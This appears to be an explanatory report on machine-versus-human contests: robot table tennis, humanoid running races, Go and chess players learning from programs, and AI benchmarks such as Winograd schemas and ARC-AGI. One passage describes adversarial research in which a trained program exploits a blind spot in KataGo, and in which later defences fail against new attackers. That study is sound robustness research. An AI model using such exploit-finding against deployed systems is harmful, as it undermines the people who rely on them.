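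Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women but only 4 of 10 against men. Hirano, who has two Olympic team silver medals, thought it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Her estimate for women is plausible, but the one for men looks generous because the three men who beat Ace had never ranked higher than 99th, 211th and 296th.

Every opponent was also new to the robot, and a best-of-three match leaves little time to learn how it plays. Ryuzaki lost his first match 11–3, 11–2 and then won the next two. Kasparov, too, needed several games to work out Deep Blue in 1996. But Shiomi came back three weeks after her first session and lost both matches. A professional who could practise against Ace for a month would be a much better test of its strength.

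In *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), Billingsley did not want to belittle the robot, but he said that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques" and that a person with two eyes stood little chance against so many cameras. Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, said the team had kept the robot's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's so that it would have to win through skillful play.

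In the 2026 matches, Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals did and with less spin, so it did not win by raw power. But its reactions were more than ten times as fast as a person's, and Hirano said it made no mistakes in a steady rally. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that most of the learning went into individual shots and that tactics and strategy can still improve. The results show that a robot with superhuman reactions and roughly human strokes can beat many professionals, but they are much weaker evidence that it has better tactics and strategy.

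Sony AI changed a great deal between April 2025 and April 2026:

- It trained the controller on shots from the earlier matches and from private sessions against professionals, and used match data to correct its models of how the ball flies and bounces.
- It doubled the size of the controller's network and made the critic about eight times larger.
- It rewarded the controller in training for moving early to where it expected to hit the ball, because professionals' shots left it less time.
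- It took more than 4 kilograms off the base and fitted stronger motors to the first two joints. By the engineers' calculations, the second joint's motor had come within 6% of its limit during play, and the new one left a margin of 54%.
- It cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

The team made these changes over the same period, so the results can't show how much each one contributed.

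### The Beijing half-marathon

Robots improved even faster at running. In April 2025 the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, which has hundreds of robotics companies, held a half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside one for people. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that only six of the 21 robots finished and that human operators guided them throughout. The winner took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, a time most human runners would beat.

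On 19 April 2026 a robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won the second race in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record, which Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon a month earlier, was 57 minutes 20 seconds. More than 100 teams took part, and nearly 40% of the robots ran without remote control, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. Mint (2026) reports that another Honor robot, running by remote control, had finished first in 48 minutes 19 seconds. The penalty raised its time to just under 58 minutes, which put it behind three of the company's autonomous robots.

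The comparison with Kiplimo is not quite fair, because the robots got help that no human runner would be allowed. Teams could pick up fallen robots and swap batteries during the race, and some swaps took less than ten seconds. Lightning crashed near the finish, and people had to put it back on its feet. Still, its lead of almost seven minutes over the human record is too large for a few such stops to explain.

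Returning teams also improved greatly, but a different team did even better, as happened in the DARPA Grand Challenge. BGR reports that the previous year's winners more than halved their time, which puts them below 80 minutes.

Four months later, robots beat several human track records at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. In the heats of the 100 metres, Tiangong Ultra ran 9.39 seconds and Lightning 9.47, both faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58, according to Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanoid robots beat men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that another robot ran 9.32 two hours later.

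| Distance | Robot, August 2026 | Human record | Robot's average speed | Human's average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9.32 s | 9.58 s | 10.7 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |

The winning time in the 1,500 metres was 6 minutes 34 seconds in 2025. In 2026, the robots had to run the races with no human control beyond the starting command.

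Tiangong Ultra ran 1,500 metres at almost the same average speed as 100 metres, while people are about 30% slower over the longer distance. A robot doesn't tire the way a person does, as long as its battery lasts and its motors stay cool. Heat was a serious problem in the half-marathon, where joints could reach 70–80°C, and some teams used liquid cooling to keep them at around 60°C.

### Outrunning a person and outplaying one

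A runner's time hardly depends on what the other runners do, and the course is known in advance. The human record is a precise, fixed target, and engineers can work on power, balance and cooling until the robot beats it. People long ago built vehicles that could outrun them, so the new achievement is outrunning people on two legs without a driver.

Outplaying a person is harder than meeting a fixed target because the opponent looks for the machine's weaknesses. A robot that handles 99% of shots may lose to a player who finds the other 1% and keeps hitting them. Its score against one player is also a poor guide to how it would do against another with a different style.

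In drone racing, pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Swift carried its own camera and computer, and had trained in a simulation corrected with data from real flights. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of a professional league in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. Because the gates don't move, a drone can usually win by flying the course faster, whatever its opponent does. But opponents can still affect a race, since drones can collide and a pilot may take risks to catch up.

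Humanoid robots remain far from the level of a professional human football team. According to RoboCup's own history, a group of Japanese researchers including Hiroaki Kitano decided in June 1993 to start a robot football competition, which became RoboCup. Its goal is for a team of autonomous humanoid robots to beat the reigning human world champions under the official rules by 2050. The competition's humanoid robots still play mainly against other robots, in small teams on small pitches.

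A robot can now run 100 metres faster than any footballer, so running speed is no longer the main obstacle. A robot player would also have to control a ball while opponents tried to take it, cooperate with teammates, and be safe to tackle. RoboCup may need to solve this safety problem, which table tennis largely avoids because players stay on their own side of the table. Even so, Ace's opponents wore helmets and pads early on.

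### What the contests added

Each match against a stronger opponent gave Ace's developers new training data and revealed errors in the simulator. They could not easily have got this information any other way, because only professionals hit professional shots. Sony AI also set itself a deadline, aiming to beat a professional by the time it published its first results in April 2026. But the company arranged these matches itself, after five years of work, and the public contests that Billingsley started had ended without producing a strong player.

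The obstacles were mostly technical. Event cameras, reinforcement learning and enough computing power for long simulations did not exist in usable form in the 1980s, and Ace also needed a purpose-built arm and a company willing to pay for it. Contests may have helped indirectly by attracting people to the field. Mukai and colleagues thank Kitano, who founded RoboCup and later became a senior executive at Sony, for the opportunity to do the work.

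There is a stronger case that the half-marathon sped up progress, since the number of teams grew about fivefold in a year. The robots had to run 21 kilometres in public, which gave companies a reason to work on cooling, quick battery changes and reliability. Yet China already had more than 140 companies making humanoid robots in 2025, and they shipped 14,400 that year. That industry would have produced stronger motors and better joints anyway. There was also no earlier race to compare, so the fall from 2 hours 40 minutes to 50 minutes doesn't show how fast robots were improving before 2025.

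The race probably directed this investment towards running more than it created it. An investor at the August games told Yicai that robots built specially for the competition tend to do better there, and that the results do not represent what robots can do elsewhere. Buying ordinary models from their manufacturers each year and running them unmodified over the same course would show how much of the improvement extends to robots not built for racing.

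## How people respond after the machines win

The best players keep playing after a program beats them, and many soon start training with it. They can face a strong opponent at any hour, see moves nobody had considered, and learn their mistakes as soon as a game ends. If this training helps, a challenge may improve people as well as machines. Board games are a good place to check, because there are records of games from long before and long after the machines' wins, and a strong program can now grade every move.

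### Practising against a chess computer

Chess computers were useful to ordinary players twenty years before one beat the world champion. They went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but a trade embargo helped keep them out of the Soviet Union until about 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, treated the delay as a natural experiment. Gaessler and Piezunka had records of over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, from 1970 to 2000. In simplified form, their model is

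rating = player effect + year effect + age effect + β × access

where access is 1 if chess computers were on sale in the player's region that year and 0 if not. The player effect accounts for people who were always strong, and the year effect for changes that reached both regions. β therefore measures how much players gained from living where they could buy a computer.

The estimated gain was about 11 Elo points, enough to raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. This small gain is an average over everyone in the region, including people who never used a chess computer, so the gain for users was probably larger.

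Western and Soviet chess differed in other ways, though, and borders opened in 1989 along with the market for electronics. Soviet players may have caught up afterwards because they could enter more foreign tournaments. Comparisons between players in the same region and year help to answer this objection, because the gains went mainly to those weaker than the best computer on sale at the time. Players also gained more in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find.

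Players with access to computers were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Early chess computers made many bad moves, but they never got tired or lost concentration, so people who practised against them saw fewer of the careless mistakes that humans make.

### Better moves in Go

Go professionals had no such partner until much later, because programs were too weak to teach them anything. That changed within about a year of AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016, when strong programs became freely available. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They graded each one with KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any person:

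quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's choice gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the move scores 97.

Researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. The earlier that move came, the more novel they considered the game. Playing a new sequence early gets harder every year as the number of past games grows, so novelty should gradually fall if players' habits stay the same.

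The quality of players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016, as did their novelty. The table shows average move quality in percentage points relative to familiar moves made before the strong programs arrived, adjusted for who was playing and how far the game had gone.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before 2016, players who departed from known sequences of moves usually reduced their chance of winning. Afterwards, doing so had almost no effect on it. Each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so an average gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 points of winning chance. That total is an overestimate, because KataGo calculates win rates as if both sides will go on to play as well as it does.

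Shin and colleagues tested whether the professionals had just memorised the program's moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. So did their replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line, and their moves well after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Memorisation can't explain all of these improvements, although a player who has memorised many good examples may also choose better in positions that resemble them.

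Something else could have improved professional play at the same time, and the study had no comparison group because every professional could use the programs. *Computers and chess masters* describes another study that did have one, made up of Go players serving in the Korean Army without access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Military service probably also left them less time to practise, so the comparison may exaggerate the programs' effect. But the sudden rise after decades of almost no change is hard to explain without the programs.

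### Did the game become more varied?

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a much smaller change in openings. He analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves. His measure of variety is the effective number of openings,

e^(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of games using each opening. Two equally common openings count as 2, but if one of them appears in 90% of games, the effective number is only 1.4.

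The variety of Go openings was high around 1980, then fell to low points in 1996 and 2012, both before any program could beat a professional without a handicap. It rose moderately once strong programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) uses this history to warn against treating a burst of novelty as a lasting change.

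The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Shin and colleagues would count a new idea at move twelve as novel, while Beheim looks only at the first two moves. Professionals seem to have kept their main openings and changed what they did next, often playing more like the program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since such a program became public in 2017.

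Some changes in style began too early for strong programs to have caused them. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fate of each group of stones depended on other groups in professional games from 1980 to 2026. High values mean that players leave many connected fights unresolved. The values were fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008 and peaked in 2016–19.

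Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to the first programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. This seems unlikely, because in 2008 those programs still needed nine free stones to beat a professional, so professionals had little reason to copy them. AlphaGo and its successors may well have caused the later peak, but the earlier rise needs another explanation, perhaps the spread of online play.

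### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Players who study a program's moves have to work out the reasons for themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people did not already have and then teach them to four grandmasters. All four had held a world championship title of some kind, and Schut and colleagues list three as rated 2700–2800 and the fourth just below 2700.

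The method starts from a position in which AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another. As the network evaluates each position along the way, it produces a long list of internal numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z(preferred line) > v · z(rejected line)

at every step. The weights then represent something that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of, which might be a strategic idea.

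The researchers filtered the candidate ideas in two stages. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each idea. They dropped the idea if that version did not get better at new positions of the same kind, which left only 2.4% of the candidates. They then removed 27% of the remaining ideas because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

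One surviving idea involved a bishop move that looked like a waste of time. The bishop provokes a pawn into advancing, then retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The advanced pawn leaves the opponent's king slightly weaker, and in one line that weakness justifies sacrificing the queen several moves later.

Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

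| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea, and Schut and colleagues give its standard error as 0.12. That looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains and two losses in whole puzzles. Even with that larger error, the improvement is probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

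The grandmasters may also have learned the simpler lesson that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced look for such moves anyway. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. They did run that comparison on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the matching examples than from random ones.

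### Correction without learning

Most players learn from programs by having one check their games. Strong chess players have had such programs since the late 1990s. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* explains that players can use them to find the best reply in a position in seconds instead of hours or days, so a player can no longer catch many opponents with the same trick.

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,000 people who played practice games against programs on Lichess, a free website that will analyse any finished game on request. People who asked for analysis got better, but the benefit disappeared once they allowed for motivation, because keener players asked for more analysis and improved more anyway.

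To separate the effect of the analysis from that of motivation, the researchers used factors that should affect only a player's access to the analysis. One was whether the player had used the feature before, on the theory that players can't use a feature they haven't noticed. But more motivated players probably notice it sooner, so the correction may be imperfect. The finding that the analysis has no average benefit is therefore less certain than the finding that motivation explains much of the apparent benefit.

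This may be partly because of how people used the analysis. They asked for it after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses, although they could presumably have learned more from the losses. Stronger players were more willing to review their losses, and the gap between strong and weak players widened, whereas the chess computers of the 1980s had narrowed it. Perhaps the effects differed because players have to think to get through a game against a computer but can click through an analysis without thinking.

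Using 42 major updates to the website as natural experiments, Riedl and Bogert also concluded that analysis from a single program made players' choices more alike.

Most evidence that AI help can weaken skills comes from outside games. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found the effect in both mathematics and reading comprehension, in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse after the researchers took it away, though weaker solvers may have asked more often. Tournament players are partly protected because the rules forbid help during a game, so they still have to make every decision themselves.

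### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo to mark ten years since Lee's match with AlphaGo. He received a two-stone handicap, which Korea JoongAng Daily puts at roughly 18 points of territory. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin won two games to one, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

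| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning passed 99% before he made a serious mistake in one corner. In the second, KataGo chose a long, intricate type of corner sequence that programs had introduced. Shin followed it for more than fifty moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board. He had planned to avoid fighting, but at move 102 he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and came out ahead. In the third game, he concentrated on territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

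Many experts had thought that even one win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts had suggested he might need six handicap stones, according to The Korea Times. Shin had spent months studying the Go program KataGo. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a professional player, thought people would have struggled even with three stones if they hadn't spent ten years learning from programs.

Three games are far too few to measure the gap. If Shin had an even chance of winning each game, he would win at least two of three half the time. With only a 30% chance, he would still do so 22% of the time. Shin would not say that he could consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap.

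The match is even weaker evidence that the gap is narrowing, because nobody had played a comparable one in 2017 or 2020. The result beat experts' expectations, but those were guesses rather than earlier scores. KataGo may also be worse at giving handicaps than at playing level games, in which case a two-stone handicap understates its lead on level terms. Shin observed that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, whereas a strong person giving two stones would set traps.

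Professionals have almost certainly become stronger since 2016, but programs have improved as well. A better test would have leading professionals play the same 2017 version of a program, on the same hardware, every few years at whatever handicap makes the games close. Changes in the handicap would show how much people had improved.

### Looking for a program's blind spots

People can also beat a program without matching its overall strength, by finding a type of position it misjudges. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to do this to KataGo. KataGo stayed fixed during the training, and the adversary could use its network to predict KataGo's replies. After training, the adversary won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any person.

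The adversary was a poor Go player that amateurs could beat. An early version won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too soon under scoring rules designed for computers, and Go players were unimpressed. The later method wins under any scoring rules. A group of stones in Go is captured when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. The network may be counting the same empty points more than once as it follows the ring around.

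Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick from the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks. But when the researchers trained a new adversary against each defended program, the adversary still won most of its games, usually with some variation on the ring. Other programs may have similar weaknesses, and Schut and colleagues cite work suggesting that AlphaZero can be misled too.

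KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat Pelrine, and Pelrine beat KataGo, so no rating scale that gives each player a single number can predict all three results.

### Human–computer teams in chess

Other players worked with the programs. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess shortly before, but with computers they drew 3–3. The programs probably prevented the tactical mistakes that Kasparov would normally have exploited.

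Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They used several ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at deciding which positions to examine further and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared how individual players performed in ordinary tournaments, in human–computer teams and in contests between programs. The players' traditional chess skills no longer gave them an advantage once programs were involved.

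Whether a person improves on the program depends on how often each of them is wrong. If a program makes 5 mistakes in 100 moves, and its human partner corrects 2 of them but replaces 1 good move with a bad one, the team makes 4 mistakes, one fewer than the program alone. If a better program makes only 1 mistake in 100 moves, and the partner corrects mistakes and spoils good moves at the same rates as before, the team makes about 1.6 mistakes, more than the program alone. As programs improve, a partner has to become much more reluctant to overrule them to keep helping.

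In most positions, a person can probably no longer improve on a chess program's moves. Riedl and Bogert give the 2025 version of the program Stockfish a rating of 3641, against which Magnus Carlsen at his peak would expect to score about 12 points in 1,000 games. A person may still help by choosing the opening or by giving the program more time on a critical move. This help should show up in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, but nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A more sensitive test would match a person and a program against the same program alone, on the same hardware, starting from positions that slightly favour one side. Each would play both sides of every position, so that a small human contribution could affect the score.

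## How often rapid improvement follows a challenge

Few challenges have scores from before they began, so it is hard to tell whether progress sped up afterwards. Dates are easier to find, and they allow a weaker test, which is whether machines matched people within about ten years of the challenge.

| Task | Challenge became public | Machines entered the human range | Parity | Years to cross the range |
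|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006, or 1997 | about 49 |
| Backgammon | 1979 | by 1979 | about 1998 | at least 19 |
| Robot table tennis | 1983 | by 2024 | not yet against the best men | – |
| Go | mid-1980s | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Draughts | 1990 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Conversation (Loebner Prize) | 1991 | no usable scores | 2025, outside the contest | – |
| Bridge | 1997 | by 1998 | not shown at the full game | – |
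| StarCraft | 2010 | 1998 | high professional level in 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet | 2010 | 2012 | 2015, with one annotator | 3 |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019 | 2019, nearly | under 1 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2019 | by 2024 | 2026 | at least 2 |
| Humanoid half-marathon | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 | 1 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026, with untrained people | under 1 |

Six of the thirteen pass, counting the near miss on Winograd schemas. Some of the challenge dates are debatable. Chess is dated from Herbert Simon's forecast, and StarCraft from an early tournament between AI programs. The Mathematical Olympiad is dated from 2019, when researchers proposed a gold medal as a grand challenge for AI, though the competition is much older. Draughts passes only because it is dated from when Chinook earned the right to play for the world title. It would be one of the slowest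 cases if it were dated from Arthur Samuel's programs in the 1950s.

### How solid the durations are

The durations for chess, draughts, Go, StarCraft and ImageNet come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about the future of AI. There is often little evidence for when machines entered the human range.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957 because an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a program rated about 800 that year. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, several years before anyone had written a complete chess program. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings and Kasparov, the top-rated person, was rated 2851. Computer lists are only loosely tied to human ratings,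 so the 1997 match is about as good an end date, and using it would cut the duration to 40 years.

*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) infers that Samuel's program had reached beginner level by about 1956, partly from a report that showing it to shareholders raised IBM's share price by fifteen points. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, because Go programs seldom entered human tournaments. The result for Go depends heavily on the starting point. The best programs were at about the level of an ordinary club player just before 2006, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player eleven years later.

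Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that AI took about 21 years to do so, although the dates given, 1998 and 2018, are only 20 years apart. The period starts with the original StarCraft but ends with StarCraft II, a different game. It also ends with AlphaStar's win over one strong professional, and AlphaStar had still not matched the very best players a year later.

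In poker, the number of years of progress depends heavily on how a beginner is defined. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years for limit hold 'em, from a program that was better than average in 1997 to one that essentially solved the two-player game in 2015. Starting instead from ORAC, a program that already seemed better than a first-time player by 1984, would give 31 years.

The three years for ImageNet cover a much narrower range of skill. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts set the untrained level by having five people take the test with no time limit. They got 74–89% right, with a median of 81%. The trained level is the 5.1% error rate of the single annotator, who had practised on a few hundred images. Nobody has spent a lifetime on ImageNet as grandmasters do on chess. The equivalent step in chess might be from a rating of 800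 to about 1200, which took programs less than ten years, since Mac Hack had passed 1500 by 1967. Image programs had also needed at least 14 years to reach the untrained level.

### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner began sponsoring a yearly contest based on the Turing test, in which judges type to people and programs and try to tell which is which. He offered $25,000 for a program that could pass as human in text and $100,000 for one that could also handle sound and pictures. Nobody had won either prize by the last contest in 2019. A smaller prize went to the most human-like program each year, often to a previous winner. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won four of the first five contests, and Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won the last four.

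Like the chess tournaments, the contest had money, publicity and a regular date, but it had no fixed scale. Its judges and rules changed, so a win did not show that a program was better than the previous year's winner. The goal was also too far away. In 1994 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber compared the contest to a prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, which would have gone to someone jumping with springs on his feet. Entrants gained more from tricks, such as changing the subject, than from work on understanding language. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues also doubt the contest's worth, though some of them had helped to develop a rival test.

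In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality in five-minute typed conversations. Judges who talked to the model and a person side by side picked the model as the human 73% of the time. OpenAI had built the model for general use, and its design drew little on the programs entered for the Loebner Prize over three decades.

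### Computer bridge

Computer bridge has had a world championship since 1997, in which programs mostly play one another. In bridge, two pairs of players first bid to decide how many tricks one side must win, then play out the cards, and each player sees only part of the deal. In 1998 Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB finished twelfth in a contest of card-play problems against more than thirty of the world's best players. Progress afterwards was slow, although that result had made it seem that programs would soon beat the best humans.

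GIB's method has a weakness that faster computers do not fix. The program deals the hidden cards at random many times, in ways that fit the bidding, and works out the best play for each deal as if everyone could see all the cards. It then picks the card that does best on average. Suppose one line of play always succeeds, while another succeeds only if the player guesses which opponent holds the queen. The program solves every simulated deal with the queen's location given, so it rates both lines at 100%, although the second succeeds only half the time in actual play.

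In 2022 NooK, a bridge program from the French company NukkAI, faced eight world champions in Paris and outscored them in 67 of 80 sets of deals. The test left out bidding and defence. Partners bid in a code that they must explain to their opponents, so a program that had learned by playing itself might do badly with a human partner. Bridge has also attracted far less money than Go or poker, and it is hard to say how much that contributed to the delay.

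### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an easier-to-score replacement for the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Each test question uses one sentence from a pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right half the time, whereas people are right about 95% of the time.

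The Winograd Schema Challenge offered $25,000 to the first team to score 90% in both rounds of a contest, and smaller prizes for programs that scored above 65% in the first round. Six programs entered in 2016 and faced 60 pronoun problems taken mainly from published texts. The best scored 58%, so none won a prize. Most of the others had only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance. The organisers offered the contest again in 2018, but it never ran again, and Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted it, reported that the sponsor had withdrawn the prize.

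| Date | Best score on the original schemas |
|---|---|
| 2011 | little better than 50% |
| 2018 | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | 90.1% |

The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), which calls it the first score better than chance. The 2019 programs were language models of the kind that beat GLUE, with extra training on pronoun problems. The challenge deserves a little of the credit, because it led researchers to build some of those problems. But most of the improvement came from general language models, which nobody had developed to win at Winograd schemas.

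It is also doubtful that the programs had the common sense the test was meant to detect. Of the 273 sentences in the standard set, 37 could be solved from word associations alone because, for instance, people repair roofs more often than trees. Kocijan and colleagues describe an experiment in which scores fell significantly once researchers corrected for flaws in the data and scoring. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the organisers that the challenge would produce clever techniques for one narrow kind of problem and no progress on understanding. The test was indeed beaten without proving much, but the programs that beat it were general ones, useful for many other tasks, rather than the narrow techniques he expected.

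### ARC and its prize

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests so that solvers could not rely on memorised knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The first version appeared in 2019. Five years later, the general model GPT-4o solved only about 5% of the puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 76%. Chollet and his colleagues replaced the test with a harder one in 2025.

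Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 and the best scored 24%. Winning methods often used a refinement loop, in which a program writes a candidate solution to one puzzle, then repeatedly tests and improves it. In the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% required for the grand prize (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*). According to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, 3,543 teams took part, and Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

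The prize may have helped, but general models reached high scores before the contestants did. Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026, and the contestants could build on a year of progress in open models. The best evidence that the contestants' own ideas contributed is a model with only 76 million adjustable weights, trained from scratch, that scored 36% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, though the puzzles were different.

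ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which for each level is

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

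up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. This makes a model that solves a level clumsily look almost as bad as one that fails.

| Month in 2026 | Best model in the standard setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
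| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, a model carries only its own notes from one move to the next. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material. Opus 5's fourfold lead over Sol was therefore partly an effect of the setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with similar features.

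ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with those features, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but they were proved wrong in six months. The comparison is with members of the public seeing a game for the first time, so it doesn't show how Astra compares with good players who have practised. The launch rules had used a stricter standard, the second-best of ten first-time players.

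### Whether progress sped up after the challenge

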